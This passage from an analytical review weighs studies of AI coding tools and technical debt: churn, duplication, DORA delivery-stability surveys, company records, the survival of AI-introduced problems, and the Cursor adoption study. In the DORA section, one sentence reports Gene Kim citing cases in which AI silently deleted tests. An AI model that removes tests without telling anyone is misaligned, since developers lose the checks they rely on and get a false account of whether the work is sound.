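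Growth in the total number of changed lines is unlikely to explain the declines in the 2026 report on its own, because they are so large. If the 70 per cent fall in moved code is a fall in its share, the total would have to grow to 3.3 times its former size for developers to be moving as many lines as before. Even the 180 per cent increase that Demirer and colleagues found for autonomous agents would bring commits to only 2.8 times their former number. AI assists in only a quarter of commits, so the total should have grown much less than that, unless those commits are far larger than the others. Developers therefore probably move less code than before, but the percentages alone can't establish how much less.

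A falling share of moved lines can still matter to maintainers when the amount of refactoring stays the same. The team in the example still moves 250 lines a month, but it now makes twice as many other changes. If a program needs more refactoring as more code is added, the team is falling behind. The share is useful for judging whether refactoring keeps pace with new code, but it is misleading as evidence that developers have stopped refactoring.

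### Who uses AI most

Yearly trends cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other changes between 2020 and 2026. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) compares developers, using records from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code of how much each person used AI in a given week. The data cover 2,172 developer-weeks on commercial teams from September to December 2025, equivalent to about 125 people working for the whole period. Harding grouped them by intensity of use, from non-users to "power users", a label meant for the top 5 per cent.

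| Per developer and week | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Diff Delta in test code | 37 | 147 | 540 |
| Minutes colleagues spent reviewing | 133 | 416 | 482 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |

Harding measured output by averaging commits, test code, the number of changes submitted for review and Diff Delta, GitClear's own measure of substantial code changes that last. Regular users had 4.2 times the output of non-users and 9.4 times the churn, or about 2.2 times as much churn per unit of output. They had 4.1 times as many copied lines, roughly in proportion to their output. They also wrote four times as much test code, which helps future maintainers check that a change has not broken anything.

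Harding then compared each developer's output with their own in the same weeks of 2024. The regular users had increased their output by only about 25 per cent. If a non-user's output is 100, a regular user's is 420, and a year earlier it would have been about 336. Roughly three-quarters of the gap therefore existed a year earlier.

Harding concludes that most of the difference comes from who uses AI and when. He thinks many heavy users are senior engineers, who tend to produce more. Others work at start-ups, where the median developer produces 89 per cent more lasting code than at a large enterprise, according to GitClear's figures. Developers also use AI more in weeks when they are building something new and have few interruptions. This last explanation is especially important because the study classifies each week of work separately, so the same person can be a regular user in a week of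 programming and a non-user in a week of meetings.

The 25 per cent figure may also understate or overstate AI's effect. Some of these developers probably already used AI in 2024, so the full effect could be larger. They had also gained a year of experience and may have moved to different projects, so it could be smaller.

The 25 per cent figure measures only output, so it doesn't show how much of the gap in churn already existed in 2024. Senior engineers who build prototypes at start-ups would probably rewrite much of their recent code even without AI.

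Churn also depends on when people commit. Suppose two developers each write ten lines and rewrite them all an hour later. If one commits only the final version and the other commits both, the first has no churn and the second has ten churned lines, even though their final code is identical. Regular users in Harding's study committed about five times as often as non-users, so more of their intermediate versions were recorded. They churned about four lines per commit, compared with about two for non-users. Harding notes that churn has many causes, including changed product plans, and suggests that senior developers use it to polish AI code before review.

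Regular AI users had more churn relative to output than power users did. Power users churned about 19 times as many lines as non-users and produced 14 times as much Diff Delta, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio for regular users was about 2.3. If AI use itself drove churn, one would expect the heaviest users to have the highest ratio. However, Harding had few power users in his sample, so their ratio may be due to chance.

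### An independent comparison

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared files instead of years or developers. They searched public GitHub repositories for code with comments that credited an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They removed false matches with rules and used a language model to classify unclear cases. They then checked by hand 100 files that the rules had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that the model had labelled, and found that 88 and 85 of the labels, respectively, were correct.

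The researchers collected 19,816 AI-generated files. For each one, they looked for two human-written files in the same repository and programming language, of similar length where possible, and found 36,467 in total. They then used the tool jscpd to find repeated code.

| | AI-generated files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | 18.69% | 25.89% |
| Lines duplicated across files | 17.20% | 24.52% |
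| Lines duplicated within a file | 1.86% | 1.72% |
| Repeated blocks per file | 0.679 | 0.534 |

The human-written code had a larger share of duplicated lines, nearly all of them duplicated across files. Mao and colleagues interpret this as systematic reuse of templates and shared utilities, though copied templates are still duplicated code for a maintainer.

AI-generated files had 27 per cent more repeated blocks per file than human-written ones, which the researchers take as a sign of smaller and more scattered duplication. But the AI-generated files were also a third longer on average, at 257 lines compared with 193. The difference disappears after adjusting for length, with 2.6 repeated blocks per thousand lines of AI-generated code and 2.8 per thousand lines of human-written code.

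Other features of the sample may have made the human-written code look more repetitive than it usually is. The commits containing the human-written files changed 345 files on average, compared with 93 for the AI-generated ones. Commits that large often add a whole library or project template, whose files tend to resemble each other. There were also nearly twice as many human-written files, which gave them more chances to match if jscpd compared only the sampled files.

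Bulk imports could also distort the study's results on churn, because developers rarely edit imported libraries. Over 90 days, the average AI-generated file had 3.19 churned lines and the average human-written file 0.275, a wider gap than Harding's. Only 2 per cent of the AI-generated files and 0.3 per cent of the human-written ones changed at all. In the first seven days, the matched comparisons showed no reliable difference in churned lines.

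If AI-generated code repeats itself less than human-written code, as the study's results suggest, its spread should lower the overall share of duplication, but GitClear reports a steep rise. Files whose authors credit an AI tool may not be typical of AI-generated code, and some of the "human" files may contain AI-generated code that nobody labelled. Something other than AI may also be causing much of GitClear's trend. The two methods can also detect different copies. A scan of the web shop's whole program could find the copied payment routine, while GitClear's count of lines copied within a single commit would miss it.

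## Delivery stability in the DORA surveys and in company records

GitClear's counts of churned and copied lines don't show what happens when a team releases the code to users. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, asks software professionals about releases in a yearly survey. In both 2024 and 2025, it found that people who used AI more reported less stable releases. The surveys mostly pick up failures soon after a release, and technical debt usually does its harm much later, so this finding may not be a sign of debt.

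### What DORA asks

For DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), researchers asked respondents five questions about how their software reaches users. A *deployment* is a release of code to the live system.

| Measure | What respondents estimate | Score it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from committing code to running it in the live system | Throughput |
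| Deployment frequency | How often the organisation releases code | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to restore service after a release damages it | Throughput |
| Change fail rate | Percentage of releases that degrade the service and need a repair, such as an urgent fix or a return to the old version | Instability |
| Rework rate | Percentage of deployments in the last six months that were unplanned and fixed a bug users could see | Instability |

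DORA combines respondents' answers on change fail rate and rework rate into a score for *delivery instability*. Respondents pick a range for each, such as 8 to 16 per cent. In 2025, 38 per cent of them put their change fail rate above 16 per cent, and 47 per cent did so for their rework rate.

These groupings are recent. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) explains that recovery time counted towards stability until 2024. DORA then moved it to throughput and added the rework rate, because the change fail rate did not fit well with the other measures. (RedMonk is an analyst firm, and Google is one of its clients.)

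DORA measures AI adoption with three questions about the last three months: how much respondents relied on AI at work, how much they trusted the quality of its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem or a task. Respondents tended to answer all three alike, so DORA treats the answers as signs of a single underlying quantity. This quantity does not measure how much code AI wrote. Two colleagues who work on the same application can also have very different adoption scores, even though the application's failed releases are the same for both.

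To estimate how AI adoption relates to instability, the researchers first draw a diagram of what they think causes what. Their simplified example has three things that could influence both AI adoption and results at work: experience, available resources and how stable the organisation's priorities are. They then compare people who are alike in such respects. In its simplest form, the estimate is

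instability = *a* + *b* × AI adoption + adjustments for the shared causes.

Both scores are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. If *b* were 0.1, someone whose AI adoption was one standard deviation above average would, on average, be at about the 54th percentile for instability instead of the 50th. The associations are modest, since DORA's chart of its 2025 estimates goes up to only about 0.2, which would correspond to the 58th percentile.

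DORA describes these results as comparisons rather than effects, because a survey taken at one moment cannot establish cause. A team with frequent failures might, for instance, turn to AI to cope with the extra work. DORA also recruited respondents through open invitations and paid panels, so they are not a random sample of developers. Google sells AI coding tools and would benefit from finding that they help, but the result on instability goes against that interest.

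### The results for 2024 and 2025

About three-quarters of respondents used AI at work in 2024. DORA estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 per cent fall in throughput and a 7.2 per cent fall in stability. According to a marketing page called *AI Impact Brief*, reported quality rose at the same time, by 7.5 per cent for documentation and 3.4 per cent for code. These percentages are changes in DORA's scores, so a 7.2 per cent fall in stability does not mean that seven more releases in every hundred failed.

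Nearly 5,000 people took part in the 2025 survey that June and July. By then 90 per cent of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours on their most recent working day. Higher AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput and still with higher instability. It was also associated with better ratings for code quality and for the product. Most respondents were not using agents, since 61 per cent said they never let AI work autonomously in the background, so the results may not hold for the way many developers work in 2026.

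DORA suggests that throughput improved because people, organisations and tools had another year to adapt. Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget that he was not surprised that throughput improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. The change may also be partly due to measurement. DORA designed a measure of AI adoption for the 2025 survey and reported that year's estimates in standard deviations instead of percentages, so the two sets of results can't be compared closely.

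DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm where AI adoption was high. Unstable delivery still went with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing the argument, made by some people, that instability matters less if AI helps a team to repair faults quickly.

DORA appears not to have published a 2026 edition of its annual survey by early October 2026, but it did publish a report that year on the return on investment from AI. According to a blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the change fail rate in that report's model rises from 5 to 6 per cent after a team adopts AI. A team that releases 100 times a month would then have six failures instead of five, or about eight if it also released 30 per cent more often.

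The same post credits DORA with finding that incidents per pull request rose by 242 per cent and monthly incidents by nearly 60 per cent. (A *pull request* is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the shared code.) Both figures match results from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering work. Faros obtained its results from company records, not a survey.

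### Larger batches and weaker checks

DORA's researchers suspect that AI leads developers to release more code at a time, and that reviewers find larger batches harder to check. But larger batches raise the change fail rate even if reviewers miss nothing extra. Suppose each change has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the release it is part of. A release that contains *k* changes then fails with probability

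1 − 0.99^*k*.

A release of five changes then has a 4.9 per cent chance of failing, and a release of ten has a 9.6 per cent chance. A team with 100 changes to deliver can make twenty releases of five or ten releases of ten, and should expect about one failed release either way. Moving from five changes per release to ten nearly doubles the team's change fail rate, but its code is no worse and its users don't see more failures.

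Batches may well have grown by this much. Demirer and colleagues, whose estimate of 180 per cent more commits appeared earlier, found only 30 per cent more releases. Together, these estimates imply about 2.2 times as many commits per release, though this is rough because the researchers estimated the two increases separately. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks between writing code and shipping it.

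Some of the instability DORA finds could therefore come from how teams package their changes, and would be weak evidence about the quality of the code. Larger batches also do real harm. When a release of ten changes fails, somebody has to search twice as many changes for the cause as in a release of five, and a reviewer will probably read a thousand lines less closely than a hundred.

In 2025, DORA measured batch size by the number of lines in a respondent's latest change, the number of changes in a release and the time a typical task takes. When teams worked in small batches, AI adoption was associated with a larger improvement in the product but a slightly smaller gain in individual effectiveness. DORA does not report that small batches weakened the link between AI and instability, so its data have not confirmed batch size as an explanation for that link, though it remains plausible.

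The other proposed mechanism is that testing and review have not kept up with the amount of code. In the foreword to the 2025 report, Gene Kim argues that teams that write code faster need faster feedback, and mentions cases in which AI silently deleted tests. He also describes a trial at Adidas in which teams that could test and release their part of the software independently gained 20 to 30 per cent in productivity, while teams that depended on a slow central business system gained little or nothing. However, the trial measured output rather than stability.

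DORA's main claim, based on results like these, is that AI amplifies both the strengths of organisations that work well and the faults of those that do not. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that, for releases, AI improves throughput but often reduces stability if an organisation's foundation is not solid.

DORA's researchers tested fifteen practices and conditions and found seven that changed how AI adoption related to other outcomes, including a clear policy on AI, frequent commits and good internal data. The clearest case is a focus on users: AI adoption was associated with better team performance in teams that had a strong one, and with worse performance in teams that didn't.

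This is good support for the amplifier claim on performance. But DORA names the outcomes that each of the seven affected, and instability is not among them. The report also describes two groups, together about 40 per cent of respondents, whose teams combine high throughput with low instability, but this doesn't show that good practices keep a team stable as it starts to use more AI.

### Faros and the strong organisations

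In *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), Faros AI rejects the idea that good practices protect an organisation. The report draws on about two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared the two quarters in which each team used AI least with the two in which it used AI most.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | up 16% |
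| Average size of a pull request | up 51% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | up 31% |
| Median time in review | up 442% |
| Bugs per pull request | up 29% |
| Monthly incidents | up 58% |
| Incidents per pull request | up 243% |

(Writers sometimes credit DORA with a 98 per cent rise in merged pull requests. That figure comes from Faros's own 2025 report, and the equivalent figure in 2026 is the 16 per cent above.)

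Faros stresses the last row of the table most, but it is hard to reconcile with the others. If monthly incidents rose by 58 per cent and incidents per pull request rose by 243 per cent, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet each developer merged 16 per cent more of them. If the total had also risen by 16 per cent, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about 36 per cent. The measures may come from different sets of companies, or a few teams that began with almost no incidents may dominate the average.

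The average size of pull requests grew by 51 per cent and bugs per pull request by 29 per cent, so on these averages bugs per changed line fell by about 15 per cent. Faros plans to examine in a later edition whether larger pull requests account for most of the decline in quality.

AI use generally grew over the two years, so a team's quarters of high use will mostly be its later ones, and Faros had no comparison group to separate the effect of AI from other changes in that time. Faros also published only the measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so readers cannot tell how many measures showed no such link.

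According to Faros, organisations with mature practices before AI suffered the same decline as everyone else. But it published only overall changes, with no separate figures for strong and weak organisations, so nobody outside the company can check this claim. Faros also has a commercial interest in the claim, because companies have more reason to buy new tools if they believe their existing practices will not protect them.

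Faros also argues that DORA's surveys measure how developers feel, and that feelings lag behind what happens in the live system. Surveys do have this weakness, and RedMonk doubts that employees will report honestly on their own effectiveness or can judge how well a whole product is doing. Yet DORA's respondents reported more instability even though most felt more productive, so the survey still picked up the problem. DORA and Faros agree that releases became less stable where people used more AI. They disagree about whether good practices help, and neither has published the comparison that would settle it.

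### Records that show no decline

Two other studies of company records found no clear fall in quality. Jellyfish, another seller of engineering analytics, has announced a preliminary paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who analysed its data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to Jellyfish, AI made coding faster and code quality did not seem to suffer. This result deserves the same caution as the one from Faros, because the paper is preliminary and Jellyfish has products to sell. Jellyfish's larger benchmark of more than 700 companies (Jellyfish, 2026) is a separate study.

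*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study by university and independent researchers, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers its data but took no part in the analysis.

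Developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers compared the change in each one's monthly output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The main estimate is a gain of 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026, although two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain gains. The company as a whole reached its target, partly because output was rising for everyone.

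| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

This table shows both proposed causes of instability, since changes became larger and people checked a smaller share of them. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly, although one would expect more reverts if thinner review lets more faults through. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their former level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times.

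Bug fixes grew faster, to 2.6 times their former number per developer. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-generated code. In the two weeks after an AI-generated change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. Some of the same researchers have found growing complexity in open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor.

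The flat revert rate is consistent with the rise in incidents that Faros reports. An incident is any failure in the live system, whatever its cause, and a team can deal with a bad change by writing a further fix instead of reverting it. If no colleague has reviewed a change, fewer people may also know it well enough to decide to revert it.

Output rose by 44 per cent in repositories that the company had created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. Total debt could rise if AI speeds up new code more than changes to old code. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so He and colleagues cannot say whether the code's age explains the difference.

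### What a stable release can hide

The payment copy shows why instability is a poor measure of maintainability. Its release is a success by DORA's measures, since the change reached users quickly and nothing broke.

Months later a colleague has to apply a new tax rule. He finds and corrects both routines, which takes him an extra 45 minutes. None of DORA's five measures captures this time. Even lead time starts only when he commits his code, after he has found and understood the two routines. If debt slows a team enough, the team may release less often. But DORA points out that technical debt, bureaucracy and burnout can all reduce deployment frequency, and that the measures alone don't show which is responsible.

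If the colleague corrects only one routine, customers who pay by bank transfer will be charged the wrong tax, and the team will have to rush out a repair. This failure counts towards instability, but it is attributed to the colleague's release, not the one that introduced the copy. DORA's survey would also link the failure to the team's recent use of AI, even if an assistant wrote the copy a year ago, because its questions about AI adoption cover only the last three months.

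Instability can also rise for reasons unrelated to debt, or because a team is removing debt. A wrong server setting can bring down a release of clean code. Merging the two payment routines makes later changes easier, but it alters the code that handles every card payment, so its release is riskier than most.

DORA's closest measure to maintainability is respondents' rating of the code quality in their main application. People with higher AI adoption gave better ratings in both years. But the 2025 adoption score includes trust in AI output, so someone who thinks AI writes good code is likely to score high on adoption and also rate the code highly. Respondents also rated the code as they saw it at the time, and some problems become clear only when someone has to change it.

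The studies of company records have a similar limit. In one of them, He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 14 days of a merge, but the first tax change after the payment code is copied may come months later.

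## How long AI-introduced problems stay, and whether they slow a project

A shortcut creates no extra work for a future maintainer if someone removes it before he arrives. In the rule for the payment copy, expected interest is *p* × *n* × *d*, where *p* is the probability that the code survives long enough for people to keep changing it. The example used an invented value of 0.8 for *p*. Several research groups have now measured how much AI-written code survives and how many of its problems remain.

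### Tracing problems to the latest version

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed problems from the commit that introduced them to the latest version of each program. They searched public GitHub projects for commits where an AI tool's name appeared in the submitting account, the author's name or email address, or a co-author line in the commit message. They kept projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, which left 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories. When they checked 100 of these commits by hand, one was no longer available and the other 99 were correctly labelled. The search misses anyone who uses an assistant without crediting it, and a credited commit can also contain human edits.

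Next, the researchers ran static analysis on each changed file as it stood just before and just after the commit. They treated a problem as old if the tool reported it in both versions with the same rule and message and at a close position. For example, an unused variable might be reported on line 40 before the commit and on line 43 after it, because the commit inserted three lines above it. They counted an unmatched report in the later version as introduced only if it concerned a line that the commit changed.

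Finally, they ran the same tools on the latest version of the file and looked for a violation of the same rule in similar surrounding code. If they found no match, they counted the problem as gone, even if someone had deleted the file.

The AI commits introduced 484,366 problems. Most were code smells, patterns that make code harder to understand or change but don't make it fail.

| Kind of problem | Share of all problems | Most frequent example | Balance of AI commits |
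|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 89.3% | Catching every kind of error at once | 432,748 introduced, 439,817 fixed |
| Correctness | 6.0% | Using a variable that nothing defines | More introduced than fixed |
| Security | 4.7% | Building a file path unsafely | About 1.5 introduced for each one fixed |

The last column shows that AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, so they did not leave the projects with more smells overall, despite introducing many new ones.

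At least one new problem appeared in 7.5 per cent of GitHub Copilot's commits, 9.4 per cent of Devin's, 10.9 per cent of Cursor's, 11.5 per cent of Claude's and 14.8 per cent of Gemini's. (The paper's abstract gives a figure above 15 per cent for every assistant, which doesn't match these detailed results.) The average number of problems per commit gives a different order, with Claude highest at 1.95, Gemini in the middle at 1.39 and Devin lowest at 0.89. The orders can differ because only 9 per cent of all commits had any new problems, and those had 17.5 each on average, so a few very large commits can determine an assistant's average. Liu and colleagues add that people may use the assistants for different work. The figures are therefore a poor guide to which assistant writes cleaner code.

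Of the 464,900 problems that the researchers could trace, 22.7 per cent were still in the latest version. In the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, a developer took only hours to fix a block that silently ignored every error. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, an undefined variable that would crash one function lasted 42 days. A web request without a time limit, which Devin added to another project in December 2024, was still there when the researchers checked.

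| Time since the problem appeared | Problems traced | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of problems that remain is roughly the same in all four age groups. This suggests that most removals happen in the first few months and that problems still present after that tend to stay, since far fewer of the oldest ones would remain if developers kept removing them at a steady pace. If so, a maintainer who arrives after a year would find nearly as many of the original problems as one who arrives after three months. This reading is tentative because the groups come from different commits and projects, and over half of the problems were less than three months old.

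The overall survival rate of 22.7 per cent is also uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 99 problems by hand and judged about 14 per cent of them to be false alarms. Their published accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 had survived, more than twice the overall rate. The sample came from commits they had already checked by hand, so it may represent only a few projects. Even so, the gap suggests that the overall rate may depend heavily on a few large commits whose problems disappeared together.

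The study has no human-written commits for comparison. Liu and colleagues explain that they could not assemble a reliable set because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. They cite earlier research in which code smells in human-written programs also lasted a long time. The survival rate they report therefore doesn't show whether problems introduced by AI last longer than those introduced by people.

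### Agent code and human code in the same projects

Researchers have compared how long AI-written and human-written lines of code last, but not how long the problems in them last. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) covers 215 open-source repositories that had accepted pull requests from both agents and people. It followed 648,959 added lines until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. By then, people or agents had modified 34.5 per cent of the lines in the average human pull request, compared with 24.1 per cent for assistants that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, and 38.0 per cent for Devin, which works more autonomously.

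To compare code within the same repository, the researchers used a *hazard ratio*. This is the chance that an agent's line will be modified at any given moment, divided by the chance for a human's line, counting only lines that nobody has modified yet. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for all agents together was 0.83, so an agent's line was 17 per cent less likely than a human's to be modified at any given moment. The difference came from the supervised assistants, which had a ratio of 0.76. Devin's ratio of 0.95 was too close to 1 to count as a difference.

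This result holds only if every pull request has the same weight. Rahman and colleagues show how weighting matters with an invented repository that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The short-lived share of the human code is 91 per cent when counted by line but 1 per cent when counted by pull request. When the researchers gave every line the same weight, they found no reliable difference between agents and people.

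In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), they then tested how much such choices matter by running 88 versions of the analysis on largely the same code. For supervised assistants, the size of the difference varied between versions, but its direction almost never did. For Devin, the result depended on the method. When the calculation treated each line as independent, Devin's lines appeared to be modified sooner than human ones in 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across repositories. But one commit often changes many lines of the same repository. Once the calculation allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 versions still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

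Rahman and colleagues summarise conflicting results from other groups. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines consistently outlasted those of every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found that people and agents modified agent code at about the same rate as human code, but more often to fix defects. When Rahman's team applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the extra defect fixing depended on how they identified fixes. Sorting commits by keywords agreed poorly with human judgement, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agree with each other.

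These studies give little support to the fear that agent code is disposable, which Rahman's team derived from GitClear's churn figures. They are less informative about debt, since a line may stay unchanged because it works well or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. The copied payment routine could last for years because both copies work. Human developers made most of the modifications to agent code, whichever way the researchers counted, so the people who inherited that code were usually human, at least in these projects up to the end of 2025.

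### Projects that adopted Cursor

Even a problem that stays in the code may never slow anyone down. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for a slowdown in projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It dated adoption from the first appearance of a file in the repository where developers can store instructions for Cursor. The study covered 806 open-source projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the person who asked the AI for code will often have been the person who later maintained it.

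To separate Cursor's effect from the effects of other changes in the same months, the researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in projects that adopted Cursor and subtracts the change in similar projects that did not. If a complexity score rises from 100 to 150 in projects that adopt Cursor, and from 100 to 110 in the others over the same months, the estimated effect is 50 − 10 = 40 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. Nobody can observe that directly, but under the researchers' main method, the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

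To find similar projects, the researchers estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and activity, including monthly activity over the previous six months. They matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar probability and the same main programming language. The match was imperfect because adopters were still younger and more active. Some of the comparison projects also used other AI tools, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice at the time, not the effect of AI itself.

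The gain in speed was large but short. In the first month, commits rose by 55 per cent and the number of lines added rose to between three and five times its expected level. After two months the gain had disappeared. Warnings from SonarQube, a static analysis tool, stayed higher, and so did its complexity score, which rises when code is harder to follow, for instance because conditions sit inside other conditions. Averaged over all the months after adoption, three ways of making the estimate gave these results:

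| Change after adopting Cursor | Main method | Older standard method | Each month's adopters analysed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Commits | +3%* | +18% | −1%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | −10%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4%* |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%* | +2%* | 0%* |

\* Too small or uncertain to distinguish from no change.

(The paper's discussion gives 25 per cent for complexity, but its results give 42.)

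The last column is a serious problem for the finding on quality. He and colleagues suggest that the method used there was too imprecise to detect the effect, because many of the monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the method's 95 per cent range for complexity, based on the published standard errors, runs from about 23 per cent lower to 20 per cent higher, which excludes the main estimate of 42 per cent higher. The first two methods adjust for how a project's size and activity change after adoption, while the third adjusts only for its traits beforehand. The researchers prefer their main method but ask readers to treat the results on quality with caution.

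Much of the rise in warnings also comes from having more code. In a further model that accounts more closely for changes in program size, adopting Cursor had no separate effect on warnings but raised complexity by 9 per cent. Maintainers of these projects have more code and more warnings to deal with, but each thousand lines may be little worse than before.

### Whether the extra complexity slowed later work

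The researchers then tested whether higher complexity or more warnings led to fewer added lines in the following month. A slow month could itself affect the code's quality, so they used older values of the quality measures to separate cause from effect, a technique known as the generalised method of moments. With program size and the recent pace of work held constant, the result for complexity amounts to

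lines added next month ∝ complexity^−0.718.

Doubling the complexity reduces the lines added by 39 per cent (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61), and doubling the warnings reduces them by 33 per cent (2^−0.588 ≈ 0.67). The paper reports falls of 64.5 and 50.3 per cent, but these appear to be a mistake, since they are the increases the exponents would give without the minus sign.

By this formula, the 42 per cent rise in complexity would reduce the number of lines added by about 22 per cent, and the 30 per cent rise in warnings would reduce it by about 14 per cent. These two effects come from separate models and probably overlap, so they should not be added together. In the same models, adopting Cursor multiplied the number of lines added by about 2.8. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel that increase, which He and colleagues consider unlikely.

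Debt can therefore explain only part of the lost speed, although the abstract calls it a major factor. The researchers think another reason is that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated, and then used it less or stopped. Their data fit this explanation, because some gain in speed remained in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions. The pattern may differ inside companies, because volunteers on open-source projects can drop a tool more easily than employees whose company has paid for it.

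Lines added are also a weak measure of speed. A developer who spends a day merging the two payment routines does useful work but may leave the program with fewer lines. Copying the routine a third time would look more productive by this measure because it adds lines.

### A planned comparison on the same tasks

None of these studies had agents and people do the same work. Coppola and colleagues plan to do this in a registered report, by having agents redo fixes that humans made years ago, starting from the same code. In a registered report, researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, so they can't choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. Their report was still at that stage and had no results.

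The researchers expect to use a sample from a dataset of 450 mature open-source projects with about 628,000 issues. They want to know whether agents change the same parts of the program as the human developers did, whether agents' fixes add more debt, and whether that debt grows faster from release to release. Editing a different part is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers will inspect a sample of such cases by hand. They will test three models, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5, all in the OpenCode agent software. Because the projects are public and the human fixes date from before 2021, the models may have seen those fixes in their training data, and this could bias the comparison in the agents' favour.

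The comparison over several releases has a larger limitation, because no agent will maintain a project for years. The researchers will instead measure how each agent fix differs from the human one and add up these differences along the project's actual history. Suppose an agent is asked to add bank transfers and copies the card payment routine, while the human developer had extended it. For the next issue, the agent starts from the human version, which has a single shared routine, and never has to work around its own copy. The method therefore leaves out how one shortcut makes the next change harder. Coppola and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a first-order approximation.

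### What a warning cannot tell a maintainer

The studies cover different tools and periods, and only the planned one fixes which models the agents use.

| Study | AI tools | Code and period | What it measures | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini, Devin | Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, up to early 2026 | Warnings from ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep | None |
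| Rahman and colleagues | Copilot, Codex, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code | Pull requests up to August 2025, followed to December | Lines changed or deleted | Human pull requests in the same repositories |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, with models from several companies | January 2024 to August 2025 | SonarQube warnings, complexity and duplication | Similar projects without Cursor, some using other AI |
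| Coppola and colleagues (planned) | Three models in OpenCode | Issues that humans resolved before 2021 | 110 measures from SonarQube, Understand and CodeScene | Human fixes for the same issues |

Three of the four studies rely on static analysis, and a static-analysis warning may never take up an hour of anyone's time. Unused variables, parameters and arguments make up about 11 per cent of the problems that Liu and colleagues found. A maintainer can usually ignore them or delete them in seconds, so *d* is close to zero however long they survive. In a rough sample of warnings from the Cursor projects, breaches of naming conventions increased most, from 12 to 33 new ones per project per month. New logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7, and security problems from 1.8 to 3.8. A 30 per cent rise in warnings may therefore increase maintainers' work by much less than 30 per cent.

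Analysis tools can also miss serious debt. Liu and colleagues analysed one changed file at a time, so they would probably have missed a payment routine copied into a separate file. SonarQube can find such a copy if enough consecutive statements are identical, but its count doesn't reflect how often the copied code will need to change, for example when tax rules do. Liu and colleagues state that their tools do not cover architecture, documentation or the adequacy of tests. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a review of 104 sources, found that AI-assisted development often increases design and documentation debt as well as debt in the code itself. More than two-thirds of those sources were informal ones outside the research literature, so this is weaker evidence than a measurement. Coppola and colleagues plan to add a tool that looks for known architectural flaws, which would cover some of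 what the current tools miss.

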